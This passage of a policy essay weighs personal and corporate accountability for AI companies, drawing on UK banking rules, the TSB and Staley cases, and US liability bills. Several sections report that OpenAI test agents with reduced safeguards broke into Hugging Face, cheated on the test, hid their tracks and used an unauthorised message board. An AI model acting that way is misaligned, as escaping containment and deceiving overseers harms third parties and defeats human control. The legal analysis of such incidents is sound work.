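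Below the senior managers, the bank itself must certify every year that staff who could cause significant harm, such as traders and financial advisers, are fit for their jobs. Basic conduct rules on integrity, care and openness with regulators apply to nearly everyone else.

As under the *Park* doctrine, the duty of responsibility comes with the post. But a manager who took reasonable steps has not breached the duty, even if the steps failed. The sanctions are fines and bans, with no prison sentence or criminal record.

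### The burden of proof and the crime of bringing down a bank

The 2013 Act that created the regime was originally harsher. If a bank broke a rule, the senior manager for that area would have been guilty of misconduct unless they could show the regulator that they had taken reasonable steps. The government dropped this reversal of the burden of proof in October 2015, before it took effect. It had decided to extend the regime to almost the whole financial industry, and argued that the reversal would be disproportionate for tens of thousands of mostly smaller firms. Banks had lobbied against the reversal, and some lawyers doubted that it was compatible with the presumption of innocence. Critics called the change a concession to the banks, while regulators said it would make little practical difference.

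The burden of proof matters most when records are poor. If nobody can establish whether a manager checked a supplier, the manager would have lost under the original rule but wins under the current one. Regulators can demand a bank's documents, so they lack evidence less often than a family suing an AI company does. But the original rule would have given managers a stronger reason to keep good records.

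Parliament kept a separate crime that the same Act created. A senior manager can go to prison for up to seven years over a decision that makes their bank fail. Prosecutors must prove that the manager took the decision, agreed to it or failed to try to stop it, and knew it might make the bank fail. They must also prove that the manager's conduct fell far below what anyone could reasonably expect of a person in that post, and that the decision caused the failure. Nobody is known to have faced this charge. The offence doesn't cover serious harm to customers if the bank survives.

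### TSB's technology failure

The case most like an AI release involved Carlos Abarca, chief information officer of TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) describes what he did and didn't check.

TSB had separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but still ran on Lloyds' computer systems. The Spanish bank Sabadell bid for TSB in 2015 and wanted to move it to a version of Sabadell's own system by the end of 2017. TSB hired SABIS, Sabadell's technology subsidiary, to build and run the new system, and SABIS hired other suppliers to help. Abarca knew SABIS well because he had been chief executive of its Spanish arm until he joined TSB. His statement of responsibilities covered TSB's technology and the design and management of the move. The regime's outsourcing rule also made him responsible for TSB's relationship with SABIS.

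The work ran late, and Abarca was instrumental in postponing the move from November 2017. The new plan soon fell behind too, and TSB departed from some of its testing plans to keep to the new date. TSB had already moved some services early, and each of these smaller moves had problems, but Abarca did not make sure that TSB formally reassessed whether SABIS could cope with the main move.

On 5 April 2018 SABIS wrote to TSB that it was confident the system would be ready. Some tests were unfinished, and the letter relied on confirmations from other suppliers, some with caveats. The PRA found that these confirmations were partly statements of good intention or expectation, not of completed work. Abarca gave the letter one paragraph in his own statement supporting the move, saying he was satisfied that TSB could rely on it. He hadn't checked whether SABIS had questioned what its suppliers told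 it, and the board never saw the letter.

TSB moved its customers over the weekend of 20 to 22 April. Online, telephone and mobile banking failed, and the problems affected all 550 branches. Some problems lasted for months. The bank paid customers £32.7 million in redress, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB's ex-information head for IT failings*. In December 2022 the two regulators fined TSB £48.65 million. Four months later the PRA fined Abarca £81,620, reduced from £116,600 because he settled.

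The direct causes were faults in configuration, capacity and code, and Abarca did not write the code or the configuration. The PRA penalised him for relying on an assurance that he should have tested. It found that his failings contributed to the disruption, but it did not have to show that a better check would have caught the particular faults. A family suing Sam Altman over GPT-4o probably has to show something similar about the missing safety tests. A duty to take reasonable steps removes the need for such proof, which is a large practical advantage because nobody can rerun a launch with better testing.

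The case also shows how narrow a named duty can be. TSB's senior executives ran the project together, under committees and a board, and Sabadell had set the original timetable, but no other TSB executive is known to have paid a fine over the project. Abarca's fine was about one six-hundredth of the bank's, so if the threat of a penalty changes how technology chiefs behave, career damage probably matters more than the money.

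### Jes Staley

Jes Staley, the former chief executive of Barclays, is the most prominent person to face penalties under the regime. In 2018 the two regulators jointly fined him £642,430 for trying to find out who had written an anonymous letter complaining about a senior recruit. GRIP's *One senior manager punished in seven years under SMCR* reported that this was the only enforcement action in the regime's first seven years.

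His second case concerned Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and sex offender. Staley approved a letter in which Barclays told the FCA that the two men did not have a close relationship. In emails, he had called Epstein one of his "deepest" and "most cherished" friends, according to the FCA's *Upper Tribunal upholds Jes Staley ban* (2025). The FCA decided to ban him from senior posts in the financial industry and fine him £1.8 million. In June 2025 the Upper Tribunal, which hears challenges to the FCA's decisions, upheld the ban. It cut the fine to £1.1 million because Barclays had by then withheld deferred shares from him, according to CMS's *Upper Tribunal Decision/FCA* (2025).

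Neither case depended on a statement of responsibilities. The rules listed in the Upper Tribunal's *James Edward Staley v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2025) are about integrity, openness with regulators and telling them what they would expect to know. The FCA could have brought much the same case if Barclays had never drawn up a responsibilities map. Staley's ban shows that regulators will act against a famous chief executive who misleads them, but it is little evidence of whether naming duties helps to catch a negligent one.

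### Why there are so few cases

The FCA's *Reference Case Number*, a reply to a freedom of information request in late 2024, has the clearest figures. The agency then had 23 open investigations into senior managers. It had closed 30 with a recorded outcome since the start of 2022, of which 28 ended in no formal action, two in a fine or public censure, and none in a ban. City AM's *FCA under pressure to close cases into senior management* reported 68 investigations since 2017, only 35 of which had closed.

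By October 2024, neither the FCA nor the PRA had used the statutory duty of responsibility, according to the law firm Ashurst. The PRA's case against Abarca relied instead on a similar conduct rule. Enforcement may be increasing, since Ashurst also found that the FCA opened seven cases against senior managers between November 2024 and July 2025, three of them against chief executives.

The law firm Latham & Watkins reports that regulators have acknowledged the regime has worked better as a deterrent than through enforcement. That may be true, but managers may instead have learned from two fines in 30 cases that they have little to fear. Choosing between these explanations requires evidence about managers' conduct.

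In a 2020 survey by the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms said that the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SMCR) had changed behaviour for the better. About 70% of the PRA's own supervisors said that it had helped them hold individuals to account, and after important meetings they increasingly asked banks to name the manager who would deal with a risk. The PRA admitted that a regulator's survey of the firms it regulates needs careful interpretation. Reid objected in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the 120 or so firms surveyed were less than a tenth of those regulated. A bigger problem is that respondents had good reason to tell their regulator that its policy was working.

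The independent evidence is more limited. The Banking Standards Board, an industry body, asks bank staff every year whether their leaders take responsibility when things go wrong. The share who agreed rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019, which fits the claim that the regime helped, but the survey has no comparison group. The PRA could not show that the regime had led to larger or more frequent pay cuts after failures. In about four and a half years, banks and insurers had reported disciplining a senior manager for breaking the conduct rules in only 16 cases, across about 7,850 senior posts.

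It is hard to find any study that tests whether the regime works by looking at outcomes such as losses, fines or customer complaints. Researchers could do this by comparing firms already under the regime with firms that had not yet joined, because it reached banks in 2016, insurers in December 2018 and most other financial firms a year later. Insurers would be a poor comparison group, though, because a similar set of rules already covered their top managers.

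### A person who answers for part of the organisation

*Is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime Changing Banking for Good?* (Hickman, 2022) describes a shift from collective responsibility towards individual accountability. The firm remains liable, however, and under the duty of responsibility the regulator can act against a manager only if the bank itself broke a rule. The bank must also write the statements of responsibilities, draw the responsibilities map and arrange the handovers, so the documents that set out personal duties also describe how the organisation works.

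Naming each senior manager's duties deals with much of the problem of many hands, the difficulty of finding who caused a failure when many people contributed to it. The regulator can instead look up who held the relevant duty and ask what that person did to carry it out.

### The 2025 and 2026 reforms

The British government now wants to halve the cost of the regime to firms. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) argues that several of the legal requirements create paperwork without improving conduct. Most respondents to the government's consultation agreed. Firms with many certified staff described doing thousands of assessments a year to produce certificates nobody used. A minority warned that without the certificates, individual accountability would weaken below senior manager level.

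The government's bill would remove annual certification from statute and let regulators replace it with lighter rules. For some senior posts, a firm would only have to notify the regulator of an appointment. The bill would also repeal the detailed statutory requirements for statements of responsibilities and leave their content to the regulators' rulebooks. It had reached the House of Commons by the end of November 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026).

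In October the regulators proposed ending certification for about 139,000 people, which the FCA thinks could help save firms £229.9 million a year (EconoTimes, *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People*, 2026). Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* warned that notification could let unsuitable people into senior posts.

The reforms keep the central duty on senior managers to take reasonable steps. An AI regulator could reasonably start by imposing that duty on a few dozen people at each company, without requiring the annual certificates for everyone else.

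### Australia's version

Australia introduced a similar regime for its large banks in 2018. A broader one, the Financial Accountability Regime, replaced it for banks in 2024 and was extended to insurers and pension funds in 2025. Firms register their "accountable persons" with the regulators, who, unlike British regulators, do not approve them in advance. Larger firms must also file accountability statements and a map.

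The main difference is the sanctions. Firms must hold back part of an executive's bonus, generally for four years, and reduce it if the executive breaches their duties. Regulators can disqualify executives, but the government dropped a plan to fine individuals for breaching these duties. Enforcement has been sparse there too. After Westpac failed to report millions of international transfers, the banking regulator investigated the bank under the earlier regime and closed the case in 2021 without action.

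### Named responsibilities in AI rules

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to the British idea. It is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. In its chapter on safety, developers of the most capable models commit to defining who is responsible for severe risks at every level of the company. The code separates four tasks:

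- overseeing how the company manages these risks, which a board committee might do;
- owning the risks, a job for executives such as the head of research;
- supporting and monitoring the owners, for example through a chief risk officer; and
- checking independently that the system works, as internal auditors do.

This is a responsibilities map without the rest of the regime. Regulators do not approve the people who hold these roles, and the code does not give them a personal duty to take reasonable steps. If a company ignores the commitment, any fine under the AI Act falls on the company.

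New York's legislature went a little further in June 2025, when it passed the RAISE Act, a safety law for developers of the largest models. That version required a company's safety protocol to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. The governor and legislators later agreed to rewrite the law along the lines of California's SB 53, which requires companies to describe their internal governance practices but not to designate anyone. The clause on senior personnel does not appear to have survived. Even the original bill penalized only the developer, not the people it designated.

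Some people at AI companies may already fall under the British regime indirectly. A bank that uses a chatbot to advise customers has one senior manager responsible for that part of the business and another responsible for the bank's suppliers. The PRA has issued guidance on senior managers' duties for trading algorithms, and prefers to assign new risks to existing posts rather than create new posts.

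### A responsibilities map for an AI company

A map for a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic might look like this:

| Post | Named duty | A reasonable step |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | The decision to release a model | Read the safety staff's objections and answer them in writing |
| Head of evaluations | Tests for dangerous capabilities | Finish the planned tests, or tell the chief executive which ones are missing |
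| Head of safeguards | Filters, refusals and monitoring of users | Measure how often the safeguards fail and act on the results |
| Head of security | Containment of models during tests | Confirm that the test environment has no working route to the internet |
| Head of product | Harm to users after release | Review reports of self-harm and change the product when a pattern appears |
| Head of partnerships | Outside suppliers and companies that build on the model | Check their assurances independently |

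When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, an investigator with a map of each senior manager's duties would have started by asking the head of security what they had done to test the containment. Without that map, the investigator has to work out who was in charge from emails and interviews.

The outsourcing duty would be especially useful. Abarca remained responsible for SABIS and for how SABIS managed its own suppliers. In the earlier example of a health service's chatbot, a manager with the same duty at the service could not avoid responsibility just by citing the developer's assurance that the model was safe.

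Reasonable steps are harder to define for AI than for a bank's computer system. But the PRA faulted Abarca for treating a forecast as a test result. An AI executive can make the same mistake, and a regulator could penalise it without first deciding how much testing is enough.

A more serious problem arises when a founder ignores the map of duties. Suppose the head of evaluations asks for another month and the founder releases the model anyway. If the founder is chief executive, they have to justify the release because it is their own named duty. The head of evaluations has a good defence if they objected in writing and, where necessary, told the board. Under the map, anyone who overrides a manager's advice should therefore take over responsibility for the decision, and the company should record this at the time. Otherwise the company could blame a subordinate who lacked the power to carry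 out their duty.

Named duties are harder to apply to a founder who holds no executive post. Under British banking law, senior people elsewhere in a bank's corporate group need approval if they have significant influence over the bank, even if they don't work for it. Anyone who wants to acquire 10% or more of a bank's shares or votes also needs the regulator's consent. An AI law could combine these rules so that such a founder would also need a statement of responsibilities.

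British regulators can do all this because a bank needs a licence to operate. AI developers in Britain, the EU and the United States don't need one, so regulators there have no general power to refuse a proposed head of safety or keep an unfit founder out of the industry. Staley's ban works because every British bank has to respect it. Without licensing, a founder banned from one AI company could start another, or move to a country where the ban did not apply.

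## What does the institutional route ask of AI companies?

Lawmakers can hold the AI company itself accountable, as well as assigning British-style duties to named individuals, which depends on licensing. They can make the company liable for damages to people it harms, allow criminal charges against it, or require it to follow rules on testing, reporting and audits even if it has harmed nobody.

So far, US states have passed laws of the last kind for frontier AI developers, and these laws penalise the company, not its leaders. Ordinary negligence law also applies to AI companies, but courts have little experience applying it to autonomous agents. No US crime clearly fits a company whose AI breaks into a computer without any human intending it. Members of Congress proposed several remedies in 2026, and one sponsor says his bill could send executives to prison.

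### The break-in at Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were undergoing an internal test with some safeguards reduced. They also entered the systems of at least one other company. Slabe recounts that the agents were trying to cheat on the test and hide what they had done. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that more than 1,200 agents used a message board that OpenAI hadn't authorised and that about 700 of them carried out the attack, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). OpenAI disclosed its agents' role on 21 July.

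The responsible company is unusually easy to identify in this case because OpenAI built the models, ran the agents and designed the test. In other cases, the developer and the business using an agent can often blame each other when it goes wrong.

It is harder to say which person was responsible. Under the release rules described earlier, OpenAI's chief executive decides whether to release a model after the tests, and these agents escaped during a test. To sue an individual, a plaintiff would have to find out who approved the reduced safeguards and who was in charge of containment, neither of whom was necessarily a founder.

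Hugging Face partnered with OpenAI to repair the damage instead of suing, which Slabe considers a rational choice for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry. A system that relies on victims to bring claims can miss cases like this. State officials stepped in using general consumer protection law. Fifteen states demanded records and tighter controls from OpenAI, and Alabama subpoenaed the company in August.

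### Suing the company

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that lawsuits under existing liability law would work better than new regulation (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). But there are few precedents on how careful a developer has to be, or on how to divide the blame between a developer and a customer who instructs an AI agent.

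If Hugging Face had sued for negligence, it would have had to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused its loss. Causation would have been easier to prove than in the chatbot suicide cases, because investigators could trace the agents' actions. But OpenAI could have argued that it had no reason to expect an escape on this scale. Many US courts also refuse to award damages for purely financial losses in negligence cases, which might exclude some of the costs of investigating a break-in.

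#### Treating a model as a product

Product liability lets an injured person sue the maker of a defective product. The plaintiff's case is mainly about the product's design or warnings, so identifying the employee who made a mistake matters less. Courts developed these rules for physical goods and disagree about whether software counts as a product.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a model bill for state legislatures to settle the point. Its summary, *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), sets out the main rules:

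- A frontier model is a product, and its developer is the manufacturer unless someone else has altered it substantially and unforeseeably.
- A developer can't defend itself by saying that the model acted on its own.
- Contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability to other businesses are void.
- An injured person can collect the full amount from any responsible company in the supply chain, and the companies then divide the bill according to how much each contributed to the harm.

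Courts deciding whether a model is defective would look at the developer's testing and security, and at how humans can control the model. The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill, would also classify AI systems as products and, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, create a federal right to sue over the harm they cause.

These bills would help a chatbot user's family more than they would have helped Hugging Face. Product liability usually protects bystanders as well as customers, but only once a company has put the product on the market, and OpenAI was still testing the models it used in July.

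#### Making developers pay without fault

Strict liability would go further than negligence. Suppose a developer is about to test an agent that has a 5% chance of escaping and doing $100 million of damage. Better containment would cost $2 million and reduce the chance to 2%. It would prevent $3 million of expected damage, so the developer should buy it.

Under a negligence rule, a developer that bought the containment would owe nothing if the agent escaped anyway, and outsiders would bear the remaining $2 million of expected damage. Under strict liability, the developer would bear that damage too, so it would run the test only if the results were worth more than $4 million to it. Victims also wouldn't have to prove which precaution the developer should have taken, which is hard when only the developer knows what was possible.

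The law professor Gabriel Weil argues for this rule. As Slabe explains, Weil puts frontier AI development in the same legal class as keeping wild animals, so the developers involved in this year's break-ins would have to pay for any damage, no matter how careful they had been.

Damages can't fully deter a company from causing a disaster that would bankrupt it. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) therefore proposes adding punitive damages in smaller cases that arise from the same risky conduct. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each year of escaping and doing $2 million of damage, and a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing a $500 billion disaster. If the developer could pay only $20 billion, victims of the disaster would go without the other $480 billion, an expected shortfall of $4.8 million a year. The small escapes would happen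 once a century on average, so a court would have to add $480 million to the damages for each one to make up for this.

No jury could calculate the 1 in 100,000 figure with any confidence. The award would also be 240 times the actual damage. The Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards of ten times the damage or more will be constitutional, though courts can consider harm that might have happened. Even so, Weil's proposal would make a developer pay heavily for a small escape that could have been much worse, like the one in July.

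The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, another model bill, would apply strict liability only to harms involving at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The July incident would probably not have qualified. A large developer could afford to pay for harms near the bottom of this range, but not for the worst ones. The bill does not require developers to hold insurance or set money aside.

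Although the bill is mainly about companies, it could make a founder liable. Its definition of a frontier developer includes any person who controls one through "day-to-day managerial authority" over developing, training, evaluating or releasing models. Courts usually read "person" in a statute to include individuals, so a founder who runs the company could owe the full damages without having done anything wrong. The bill exempts passive investors and board members without that authority, so it would probably miss a founder who gave up daily management but kept voting control.

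The bill's ban on shifting liability also seems to go further than intended. It voids any contract that requires someone other than a frontier developer to cover a frontier developer's liability. This would protect small businesses from one-sided terms, but an insurance policy is also a promise to cover someone's liability. Read literally, the bill would stop developers from buying liability insurance, and victims would have less money to collect from. A company could still cover its founder's damages, because the company is itself a frontier developer.

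#### The Illinois liability shield

In April 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have protected frontier developers from liability for "critical harms". The bill's thresholds of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, were close to those in the Future of Life Institute's bill, but SB 3444's liability rule was nearly the opposite. A developer would not have been liable if it had published its safety protocol and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

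OpenAI said the bill's approach would reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology. Companies need some certainty about what the law expects of them, but the bill would have protected a developer that was merely careless. It also made that protection depend on publishing reports, whether or not they described good safety work. The bill does not appear to have become law.

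### Charging the company with a crime

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. Johnson (2026) writes in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that prosecutors must show the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to break into Hugging Face. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybercrime unit, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the current law. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing in September that the reports on the incident would read like an indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee".

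An American company is criminally responsible for what its employees do within the scope of their jobs and for its benefit. In England, a company is responsible if a senior manager committed the offence while acting within their authority. Both rules require that a person had a guilty mind.

#### Diamantis and the AI employee

The law professor Mihailis Diamantis argues that if a company controls an AI system and benefits from what it does, the law should treat the system's conduct as the company's own, much as it does with an employee's. Courts could infer a guilty state of mind from a pattern of harmful conduct. All the existing law on corporate crime would then apply to AI, and Congress wouldn't have to define new offences.

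Both of Diamantis's conditions would be open to dispute in the July incident. The agents had escaped OpenAI's control, although OpenAI had built and started them. They were cheating on OpenAI's test, which made the results less useful to the company. A prosecutor could reply that employers are often responsible for employees who break rules to hit a target.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* raises a different objection to applying employer liability rules to AI. In civil law, an employer is liable only if the employee committed a wrong. An AI system has no legal duties to breach, so there may be no wrong for which the employer could be liable. The think tank would prefer the law to impose duties on AI agents themselves.

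Slabe has three objections of his own. First, under Diamantis's rule a company would be as guilty after taking every precaution as after taking none. Second, a court would need a pattern of conduct to find a guilty mind, and investigating such a pattern is complex and expensive. Third, prosecutors would have to match what an AI did to the elements of a crime written for humans.

#### Slabe's failure-to-prevent offence

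Slabe prefers a failure-to-prevent offence. Under a UK law of 2023, a large organisation is guilty if someone associated with it commits fraud intending to benefit it, unless the organisation proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. In Slabe's version for AI, the prosecutor would have to prove that:

1. an AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set by statute, whatever the system "knew" or "intended"; and
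2. the company developed and deployed the system, whether for the public or only for its own staff.

The company could then avoid conviction by proving that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence.

OpenAI would therefore have had to explain in open court how it contained its test agents and why it thought this was enough. Slabe puts the burden of proof on the company because the company has the evidence. As the last section described, Britain dropped a similar reversal of the burden for senior bankers after complaints that it was unfair to individuals. That complaint is weaker for a company, which can't go to prison.

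A court could order a convicted company to withdraw a model, or put it on probation and make it build a compliance programme under supervision. A victim's claim for damages would not normally lead to such orders. US law already has something similar for banks, which commit a federal crime if they wilfully fail to maintain an adequate programme against money laundering. TD Bank pleaded guilty over such failures in 2024.

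The proposal has two difficulties. Legislators would have to choose the harm threshold, and because the damage in July was limited, a high threshold would exempt the kind of near miss that Slabe worries about. Juries would also have to decide what counts as reasonable containment before the industry has agreed on it. They face the same question in negligence cases, but a criminal conviction carries more stigma.

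Individuals could not be prosecuted under Slabe's offence. He argues that a conviction would still affect the people behind the company by threatening shareholders' money and officers' careers. This depends on the board and the market reacting, and a founder who controls the board may keep their job.

### Rules on frameworks, reports and audits

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect that month. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent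 audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

A safety framework is a developer's published account of how it assesses and limits severe risks. California can fine a developer that doesn't follow its own framework. But developers write these frameworks themselves, so a cautious company that sets strict rules has more ways to violate them than a careless company that sets vague ones. A company can also change its framework, as OpenAI was doing this summer, if it publishes the new version and its reasons.

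Only the California law was in force in July. A Lawfare analysis by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, cited by Slabe, concluded that the new state laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. California counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a break-in at a software company usually injures nobody. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only when the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue about whether the agents' attempts to hide their tracks met that standard.

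An auditor might have done more by checking before the test whether OpenAI's containment matched the company's written rules. Audits work best when the rules are specific. If a framework required only "appropriate" containment, an auditor would have little to compare with the actual test environment.

The White House has relied more on pressure than on statutes. In September, AI executives signed a set of safety commitments that President Trump called "morally binding", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). In October, his AI task force said companies must "immediately disclose" incidents. It warned that it would not tolerate delays but didn't specify a penalty. Ohm told senators that no law requires a company to report hacking or misuse of its most advanced models.

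### Do the federal bills reach individuals?

The FRONTIER Act, introduced by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would turn the state rules into a stricter national system. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Trahan's office describes three tiers of developer. All frontier developers would publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents. Large developers would also write and follow a safety framework and pay for an annual audit. The largest would have to hire an independent, government-licensed verifier to continuously assess whether their precautions were adequate.

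The bill would fix some weaknesses in the state laws. A new official at the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so companies could no longer write all of their own rules. The summary also lists loss of control as a critical safety incident even if no one is injured, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the July break-in. But the developer would choose and pay its verifier, as Enron chose and paid Arthur Andersen. Apart from licensing and oversight, the only safeguard against this problem in the summary is a yearly report to Congress on the verifiers' independence.

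The bill's duties fall on entities, but an individual could be prosecuted if a company defied an order from the Commerce Secretary to stop developing or using a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A wilful violation would be a crime, in addition to carrying a penalty of up to $10 million per day. Federal law treats a person who commands a crime as if they had committed it, which could include whoever decided to defy the order. The UK's Online Safety Act similarly puts managers at risk for disobeying a regulator, not for the original harm.

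The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing their own rules on frontier safety reports, audits and incident reporting, a provision aimed at laws like those in California, New York and Illinois. General state law would still apply, so families could still sue over a chatbot. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), a separate Senate draft combines a duty of care for AI companies with a similar override of state AI laws.

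#### Hawley and Murphy's bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). According to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, an operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that would recklessly cause damage by hacking, and a developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of it.

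OpenAI would have been in a difficult position under the developer rule. It tests its models for hacking ability, so it could hardly deny knowing about that ability, and the case would mostly be about its precautions. The "should have known" standard is also much easier to meet than the intent requirement in current hacking law. The egg producers' case showed that US courts are uneasy about imprisoning officers who were not at fault, but a carelessness standard at least requires some fault.

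In the headline announcing the bill, as distributed by Targeted News Service, Murphy's office told AI developers to put safety first "or Face Prison Time". Murphy has also said that executives could go to jail. A company can't go to prison, so a prison sentence would require an individual defendant. The reported terms cover "developers" and "operators" but don't assign liability to a chief executive by title. If courts read "developer" to mean only the company, prosecutors would need to show that an executive conspired in the offence or helped to commit it. A sponsor who wants the law to reach executives would do better to define which posts it covers.

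Roll Call reports that Hawley invited OpenAI founder Sam Altman to the hearing before the bill's introduction, and that Altman declined. Hawley did not compel him to appear. OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the previous Friday and had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks.

#### The CLAIM Act and the Kill Switch Act

Trahan has also published a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. According to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers over harm caused by their agents. That would help a victim like Hugging Face, which was not OpenAI's customer in the test and had no contract to rely on. Trahan's announcement and the press coverage describe claims against developers and mention no special rule for executives. A victim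 would presumably still have to rely on the ordinary rule of personal participation to sue a founder.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill, might help such a victim indirectly. It would require companies to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve forensic records, including the model's weights and data on its activity, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. These records would mainly show what the agents did. Investigators would also need the company's internal messages to find out who approved the test, and a better bill would require companies to keep those too.

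### Judging the system instead of the person

Petrin makes the fullest argument for concentrating on the organisation. He fears that autonomous AI will leave courts with no human wrong to attribute to a company. The problem is clearest in UK and Canadian law, as he describes it in *AI Accountability from the Outside In* (2026). A company there is directly liable only through a senior person who counts as its "directing mind", and indirectly liable only through an employee who did something wrong. If nobody did anything wrong, the victim loses against both the company and the individuals.

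Petrin would instead ask whether the enterprise as a whole met an objective standard of care. Some US courts already do something similar by combining what different employees knew. Suppose one team knows that a test environment has a weakness, and another knows that the agents tend to cheat when a task is impossible. Neither team knows enough to expect a break-in, but the company does if a court combines their knowledge. The victim can then win without finding one employee who knew everything.

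Petrin doesn't think the gaps in current law are large, since most harm can be traced to some corporate failure in design, testing, warnings or supervision. He identifies two exceptions. The first is when everyone took reasonable care and unforeseeable harm still happened, and the second is when an offence requires an intent that no person or company had. The July incident may fall under the second exception for the hacking law, but probably not under the first, since OpenAI could have tested its containment. Petrin rejects treating AI as a legal person, and he prefers duties on the company to strict liability.

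Petrin expects the personal fault of managers to matter little in the long run. Courts would instead judge directors and officers by the systems and safeguards they set up. British regulators took a similar approach to TSB's technology chief, whose mistake was a weak check on a supplier. A standard for the organisation can therefore also become a standard for an individual, provided the law makes that person responsible for building the safeguard.

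#### Who bears a company's fine?

The main objection to the institutional route is that shareholders pay the fine while the people who made the decision keep what they gained from it. In the Prime case, Amazon paid and its executives did not. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion over privacy, and the company's shares rose when the news broke because investors had expected a fine of about that size. The settlement left Mark Zuckerberg in charge, and the rise in the share price probably made him richer that day.

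A smaller company may no longer have the money to pay a judgment by the time a court issues one. Character.AI's founders returned to Google under a 2024 licensing deal that, Garcia alleged, left only a shell of a company. Kentucky sued the company and its founders in January 2026. Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that the company announced its bankruptcy that October. A liability rule that covers only the company, however strict, is then of little use to a victim.

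Defenders of company liability can reply that founders usually own a lot of shares. A founder with 15% of a company loses $150 million when it pays an unexpected $1 billion fine, which is more than any fine on an executive described so far. This argument works well for a founder with a large stake, but not for a hired head of safety or a chief executive with few shares. It also works badly when the possible gain is much larger than the fine, since the same founder would gain $7.5 billion if releasing a model early added $50 billion to the company's value.

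They can also cite Petrin's point that a lost lawsuit puts directors on notice. Shareholders can then sue the directors on the company's behalf for failing to supervise it. But in Delaware, the shareholders must show that the directors made no good-faith attempt to set up a monitoring system or knowingly ignored clear warnings. A board that received regular safety reports and did little about them can often defeat such a suit. Any money the shareholders recover goes to the company, not to the person its AI harmed.

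## Does personal exposure make leaders more careful?

Founders who might lose money, a career or their freedom over a release probably take more care with it, provided they expect to be penalized and can't pass the penalty to someone else. The best evidence comes from American banks in the 1870s, which took more risks when the law protected part of their bankers' household wealth from creditors. Studies of bank shareholders in the Great Depression and of company officers in Nevada mostly suggest the same, but economists dispute both sets of findings. Nobody appears to have tested whether this holds for AI companies.

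### When a fine on the company is enough

The economic argument starts with a company that can always pay for the harm it causes. It will buy any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, and it will pass the incentive on to its staff by dismissing careless managers or cutting their bonuses. It will also raise its prices to cover the remaining harm, so customers will buy less of a dangerous product. On these assumptions, personal fines have no added benefit.

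Arlen and Kraakman (1997) argue in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* that if everyone were rational and could pay for the harm they did, the law could rely mostly on penalising individuals rather than companies. But employees often can't pay, and an employer can usually identify a careless employee more cheaply than the state can. Making companies liable gives them a reason to do so.

Arlen and Kraakman recommend a high penalty for companies, with a discount for those that monitored their staff and reported wrongdoing, though the penalty would never fall to zero. Under a flat fine, a company that investigates its own staff mostly increases its chance of paying. They treat penalties for individual managers as a separate supplement. The case for a supplement is stronger at a large public company, whose managers bear much of the burden of precautions but don't directly pay its fines.

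### When the company can't discipline its staff

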